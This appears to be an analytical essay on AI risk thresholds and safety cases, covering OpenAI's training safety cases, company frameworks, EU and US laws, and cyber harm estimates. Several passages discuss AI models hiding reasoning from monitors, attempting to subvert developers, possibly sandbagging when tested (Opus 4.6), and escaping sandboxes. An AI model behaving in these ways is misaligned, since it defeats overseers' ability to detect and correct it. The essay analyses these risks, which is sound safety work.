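An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses can therefore safely claim only that the chance of failure per use is below about 1.1%, and most of that comes from her 1% doubt. This calculation uses Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula and assumes that failure is certain if her argument is flawed. To claim one in a billion in this way, she would have to be more than 99.9999999% sure, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that confidence.

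Test results help more when the expert has good reason to think that a system might contain no dangerous fault. If she is 90% sure of this and then sees a million clean tests, the same pessimistic approach gives a chance of failure on the next use of at most about 4 in 100 million. The rule of three alone gives 3 in a million. Nobody could honestly be 90% sure that a large language model has no dangerous fault, but that might be a fair estimate for a short program that cuts off a model's power.

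Pairing a complicated safeguard with a simple one means that safety doesn't rest on either alone. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, for example, has a computerised shutdown system and a simpler one that works without software. If the complicated system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one has any fault, both fail at most about once in ten million demands. Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the first system's failure on a demand doesn't change the chance that the second is faulty. Common causes can break that independence. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

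Engineers can sometimes prove more about simple components than any test could show. In 2009, Australian researchers finished a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system called seL4, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, would be much harder to break out of if it were built on such a core. The proof still assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification forbids the right things. It also wouldn't prevent a model from persuading an employee to give it access to outside systems.

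No one can use these methods to show that a superintelligence has less than a one in a billion chance of causing extinction. But people can use them to check more modest claims, such as that a particular model can't leave a particular building unless at least two separate safeguards fail. Whether claims like that are enough depends on how low the acceptance threshold is.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

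On 28 September 2026, while it had paused training its most capable models, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because unexpected behaviour appears at each new level of capability.

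The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor models. Developers would fix tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of everything agents do. The Indian Express adds that the programs that score a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, since a model penalized for its thoughts might learn to hide them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model could pass and still need a separate safety case before anyone used it.

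The procedure allows for the safety case being wrong. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alarm in time. A newly discovered weakness that undermines the case also triggers plans to pause every affected run.

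An independent dissent is a sensible way to lower the chance of an undetected flaw. If a dissenter catches nine out of ten serious flaws, a safety case that had a 1 in 10 chance of containing one is left with about a 1 in 100 chance of containing one that nobody caught. A dissenter from the same company, with the same training and hopes for the product, may catch fewer. Unless the company also sets an acceptance threshold, each leader with a veto has to apply their own.

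thezvi welcomes the list but doesn't think that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about listing the known risks one by one, which leaves out the ones nobody thought of. He would also like the company to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would give investigators much more to count. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, a company that counts only successes sees one hundredth of the evidence about how its models behave.

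By 18 November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Two days earlier, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have a team of six inside the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

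The claim about detection supports two of the others. If monitors catch a share d of all attempts, and nobody has seen an attempt in n uses, the rule of three becomes:

rate of attempts < 3 / (d × n)

If monitors that catch every attempt find none in 30,000 uses, this shows that attempts happen less than once in 10,000 uses. If the monitors catch only one attempt in ten, the same record shows only that attempts happen less than once in 1,000 uses. If a model can hide its reasoning completely, the monitors catch nothing, and the record doesn't show how often attempts happen. Apollo can plant fake attempts to measure how many the monitors catch, but a model trying to avoid detection might hide its attempts better.

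## The thresholds AI developers and governments use now

Test results and safety cases can show that a risk is below a threshold only if someone has set one. AI developers and governments have set many thresholds since 2023, but most are triggers for more safeguards, and under nearly all of them the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks from their models, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. These thresholds resemble the upper limit in British nuclear regulation, above which an operator must reduce the risk or stop.

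But the companies were free to define their thresholds by capabilities instead of risk, and most did. A month after the summit, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it was unclear whether capability thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so this threshold mainly helps regulators identify which models need a closer look.

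Developers of these models can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. They must write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Developers sort models into tiers, mainly by capability, and explain how they will judge whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

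The code comes closer than any other rule to requiring an acceptance threshold, because the developer has to judge the risk that remains after its safeguards. But the developer also proposes the threshold, so two companies could choose thresholds that differ tenfold and both claim to follow the code, unless the EU's AI Office objected.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm a model could materially contribute to in a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures.

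These figures describe how bad an accident would be but not how likely it is. HSE paired its figure of 50 deaths with a maximum frequency, but SB 53 sets no maximum frequency. It requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and follow them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law penalises a developer only for breaking its own rules. A company with lax rules could therefore comply more easily than one with strict rules.

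The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was an acceptance threshold, though a vague one, and the final law leaves it out.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

METR reviewed twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight had conditions for halting its development.

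OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattack capability. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets on its own. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore reach one of OpenAI's levels but not Google DeepMind's threshold if its capabilities weren't expected to cause that much additional harm.

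Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capabilities that call for more protection and what a developer should be able to argue once a model has them. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't specify how large an increase would be significant, although this standard sounds like an acceptance threshold. The standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will.

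| Threshold | What it measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | Trigger |
| EU code of practice | Tiers of risk that the developer defines | Acceptance threshold, at a level the developer proposes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Size of the harm | Neither, since it has no probability |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Capability | Trigger |
| Google DeepMind's cyber level | Expected harm from the model's help | Trigger |
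| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Capability | Trigger |

### Working back from risk to capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a way to connect the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. It then maps the steps that lead from a model to harm, and works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the trigger thresholds.

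Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. Twenty groups attempt it each year, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If all twenty use the model, its help may raise each group's chance to about 6 in 100,000 before the added risk reaches the limit:

20 × (6 − 1) / 100,000 = 0.1%

The trigger should therefore be a model that makes success six times as likely. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, it could make success 51 times as likely for the other two before reaching the same limit. A capability threshold that ignores safeguards and the number of attackers would be the same in both cases.

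Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets the limit in advance is less able to call a risk acceptable just because it has already built the product. It can also spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most, and drop safeguards that turn out not to work. But risk estimates for AI are unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

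They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. This is sensible if someone actually calculates the risk. Otherwise, a company has only a list of worrying abilities, with no estimate of the risk they pose.

### A worked figure for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the calculation for attacks with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They estimate expected harm by multiplying three numbers:

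expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One of their ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts per year without AI, and that public access to the model would add a tenth as many again. They also assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million:

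5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion per year

The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Real companies' networks differ from the simulated one. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, which would put the extra harm at about $1.7 billion. They acknowledge the difference between the two estimates but don't resolve it.

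Across all ten types of attack, the extra harm totals $67.9 billion per year, compared with about $500 billion from cybercrime without AI. The $500 billion figure is uncertain, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The table shows how the extra harm depends on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $135.8 billion |
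| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with filters on harmful requests | $39.3 billion |
| Only customers the developer has checked | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use a rough limit of $1 billion per year, borrowed from SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. To get below the limit, safeguards would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues guessed the figures for checked customers and filters. They left collecting real measurements, such as how often criminals get past identity checks, to later work. Those measurements are scattered across many sources and may not all be public. The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements matter.

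One proposed rule would require extra safeguards for any model that completes the whole test attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with a fixed amount of computation. This rule is easy to check, but ten attempts may be too few. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten. More computation also raises the success rate, so a model that stays below the threshold with a small amount of computation might cross it with more.

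The trigger also doesn't match the risk limit. About $50 billion of the extra harm comes from simpler crimes, mostly phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords), business fraud and common malware. By Anterola and colleagues' own figures, a model that never completed the test attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm per year if it helped as much with those crimes. That is fifty times the limit, yet the model wouldn't set off the trigger. They say the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks a real change in what models can do. That is a reasonable way to choose a trigger, but it means they didn't derive it from an acceptable level of risk.

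Their total also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which could reduce it considerably. If AI defences prevented 75% of the harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion. The conclusion about public access would still hold, but the exact total matters when comparing the harm with the model's benefits.

### Why biological weapons have no number

Anterola and colleagues didn't produce a figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. An estimate would consist of expert opinions that no later data could correct, whereas researchers can check an estimate for cyberattacks against the attacks companies report every day.

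Some tests of AI models measure knowledge, and leading models already score near the maximum on one widely used set of questions about planning an attack. On a test of practical virology, they score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. But an attacker also has to do physical work in several stages, and written tests don't measure the hardest stages well.

Help with an easy stage may make little difference. If a person already has a 90% chance of getting through the planning, perfect advice could raise the chance of completing the whole attack by only a ninth of its current value. This is reassuring as long as the physical stages stay hard, but Anterola and colleagues think that automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are already making some of those stages easier.

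Anthropic has run trials closer to the full process, comparing experts who had a model's help with experts who didn't. Experts helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without help. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without margins of error, so the differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

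Even a reliable factor of 2 wouldn't establish the absolute risk, because doubling a 1 in a billion chance is very different from doubling a 1 in 1,000 chance, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. The three companies word their lower thresholds similarly, so they could agree on a shared trigger fairly easily, but they would still have no evidence about how much risk lies below it.

### A trigger for faster progress

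Developers also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate, if automation plausibly explains most of the increase. The two are similar if "several months" means three. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual, and double the rate for a year gives 24 months, also 12 more than usual.

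Anterola and colleagues suggest a common threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in 134 days:

16 / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points per year

Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend of about 16.4 points per year. It didn't reach the threshold of a year of doubled progress because the faster pace lasted only a few months. The index also doesn't show whether automation caused the speedup.

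Anthropic has since made its own threshold harder to reach. The July 2026 version of its policy compares the rate of progress with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it had seen without much help from AI. This helps rule out ordinary bursts of progress, but it also delays the response to a real acceleration.

A speed threshold is only a trigger. Nobody has shown that AI progress at four times the old rate is safe. The threshold also works in retrospect, because a model's effect on research appears only in later models.

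### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

A developer can often argue that its model adds little risk because people could get much the same help elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a single release decision. If criminals can already download a model that writes malicious software, withholding a slightly worse one protects almost nobody.

Applied to every release, though, this rule lets the total risk grow. Suppose it allows each new model to make a certain attack 10% more likely than the best existing model does. After ten releases the attack could be 2.6 times as likely as at the start, and after 25 almost 11 times as likely, even though every developer has complied. With the same increases, a rule that compared each model with the original level and allowed at most a doubling would block the eighth release.

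Two developers can also use each other as an excuse. If both have equally dangerous models, each can argue that releasing its own adds no risk because the other will release anyway. Each may be right about its own model, but the two releases together add all of the risk.

Some companies set their thresholds against a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These comparisons show how much all AI developed since the baseline year has changed the danger, so they are useful for judging total risk. But they may overstate how much risk one company could prevent today by keeping its model private.

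OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. If each developer matched the weakest rival in turn, safeguards would weaken even though the thresholds that trigger them stayed the same.

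### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic once committed to something close to an acceptance threshold. The first version of its policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards it would need at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have those safeguards ready before reaching the next level.

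In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with one that no longer commits it to bringing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry recommendations only if it is confident that competitors are following them too. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

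The argument may be right. If the industry as a whole creates a 5% risk and one company accounts for a fifth of it, that company can't bring the total below 4% by stopping, and it could increase the total if its customers moved to a more careless rival. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody is responsible for keeping the total below any level. An acceptance threshold for the industry would need someone with authority over all developers.

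Anthropic also changed individual thresholds. In April 2026 it wrote that many models already gave the "significant help" described in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. It said the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind. It revised the threshold in May, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). A model now meets the threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

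The new wording describes the danger more precisely. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models reach the old one, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an obligation. The company could make this easier to judge by reporting each model's results under both versions for a while and by asking an outside body to approve the change.

### From "very low" to "low"

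Anthropic also publishes an overall judgment of the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion.

On 14 August Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said it didn't plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

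Raising the rating was a good sign because it showed that bad news could change the company's mind, but it also showed how little the earlier rating could guarantee. Verbal ratings are also hard to compare with a limit. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a million and another 1 in 1,000, and neither can tell from the word whether "low" is still acceptable.

An outside reviewer had already questioned another of Anthropic's ratings. In February, the company claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim, and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. The risk may still have been as low as Anthropic claimed.

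### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, had its first real test in 2026. The company's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and it paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it began to release the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

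Critical, the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, didn't stop a release. The release was consistent with the framework, because Critical requires safeguards and OpenAI judged that it had them. But a reader who took "Critical" to mean an unacceptable level of risk would have expected the company to withhold the model.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of its behaviour in internal tests, which capability thresholds don't cover. The company had released a model that crossed its highest cyber threshold, then held back the next one for being less trustworthy. Both decisions may well have been right, but people outside the company couldn't check either against a stated level of acceptable risk.

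### Whether imperfect thresholds help

These thresholds have had some good effects. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step test attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and limited some uses to customers it trusted. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required no action at that level and outsiders had no earlier promise to hold the company to.

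Written thresholds also give critics something specific to examine. METR could find fault with Anthropic's reasoning because the company had written it down and shared private material with the reviewers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the company's risk reports at first but came to value them because they reveal alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. Waiting for reliable risk estimates before setting thresholds would mean building much more capable models with no agreed point at which to add protection.

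The main objection is that people will mistake a trigger for an assurance of safety. A news report that a model "did not reach the critical threshold" makes the model sound safe, though it may mean only that the model failed a particular test. Politicians who believe that companies have the danger under control may also see less need for laws.

Thresholds can also mislead people who plan around promises that don't last. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so careful readers had some warning. But a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one before it reached that point.

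A threshold that triggers action is useful even if nobody knows the acceptable level of risk, just as a smoke alarm is useful to someone who has never estimated the chance of a fire. But it gives false assurance when a company treats staying below it as proof of safety. Developers could reduce this risk of false assurance by stating, next to each test result, what the test didn't cover and how much risk they think remains.

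### Who may declare the risk acceptable

A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it could honestly calculate that the release is good for its shareholders.

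Koessler and colleagues therefore regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on risk, but they want companies to start experimenting in the meantime. A regulator can set the same limit for every developer, which would also address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

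For now, outside review depends largely on the companies' cooperation. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic's mission has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it has to approve the reviewers. This gives the company's managers less control over who reviews the reports. Still, a reviewer can only publish criticism and can't stop a release, as a regulator with legal powers could.

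Regulators have weaknesses too. They may lack staff who understand the newest models and depend on the developers for information. Elected leaders can press them to approve a product that would create jobs or provide a military advantage. A regulator in one country can't limit a developer in another, so it could declare its own industry's risk acceptable while the total risk remained too high. For this reason, Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence.

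Paul Christiano, a former government safety official, judged in September 2026 that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that disagreed would have to say what level it considered acceptable and why it expected to reach it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

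The first condition concerns whether anyone can show that the risk is low enough. Agreement among scientists would be harder to get than approval from one company's safety team, because critics would also have to find the evidence convincing, though it wouldn't be proof. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how low the risk must be. Two researchers could agree that the chance of disaster was 1% and still disagree about whether that was safe.

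The second condition rests on the view that scientists can estimate a risk but have no special right to accept it for everyone else. It would also be hard to meet. Layfield had found the public too poorly informed to judge nuclear risk, and superintelligence is harder to understand than a reactor. Britain could leave the decision about its reactors to Parliament, but a superintelligence that escaped control could endanger people in every country, and no parliament represents them all.
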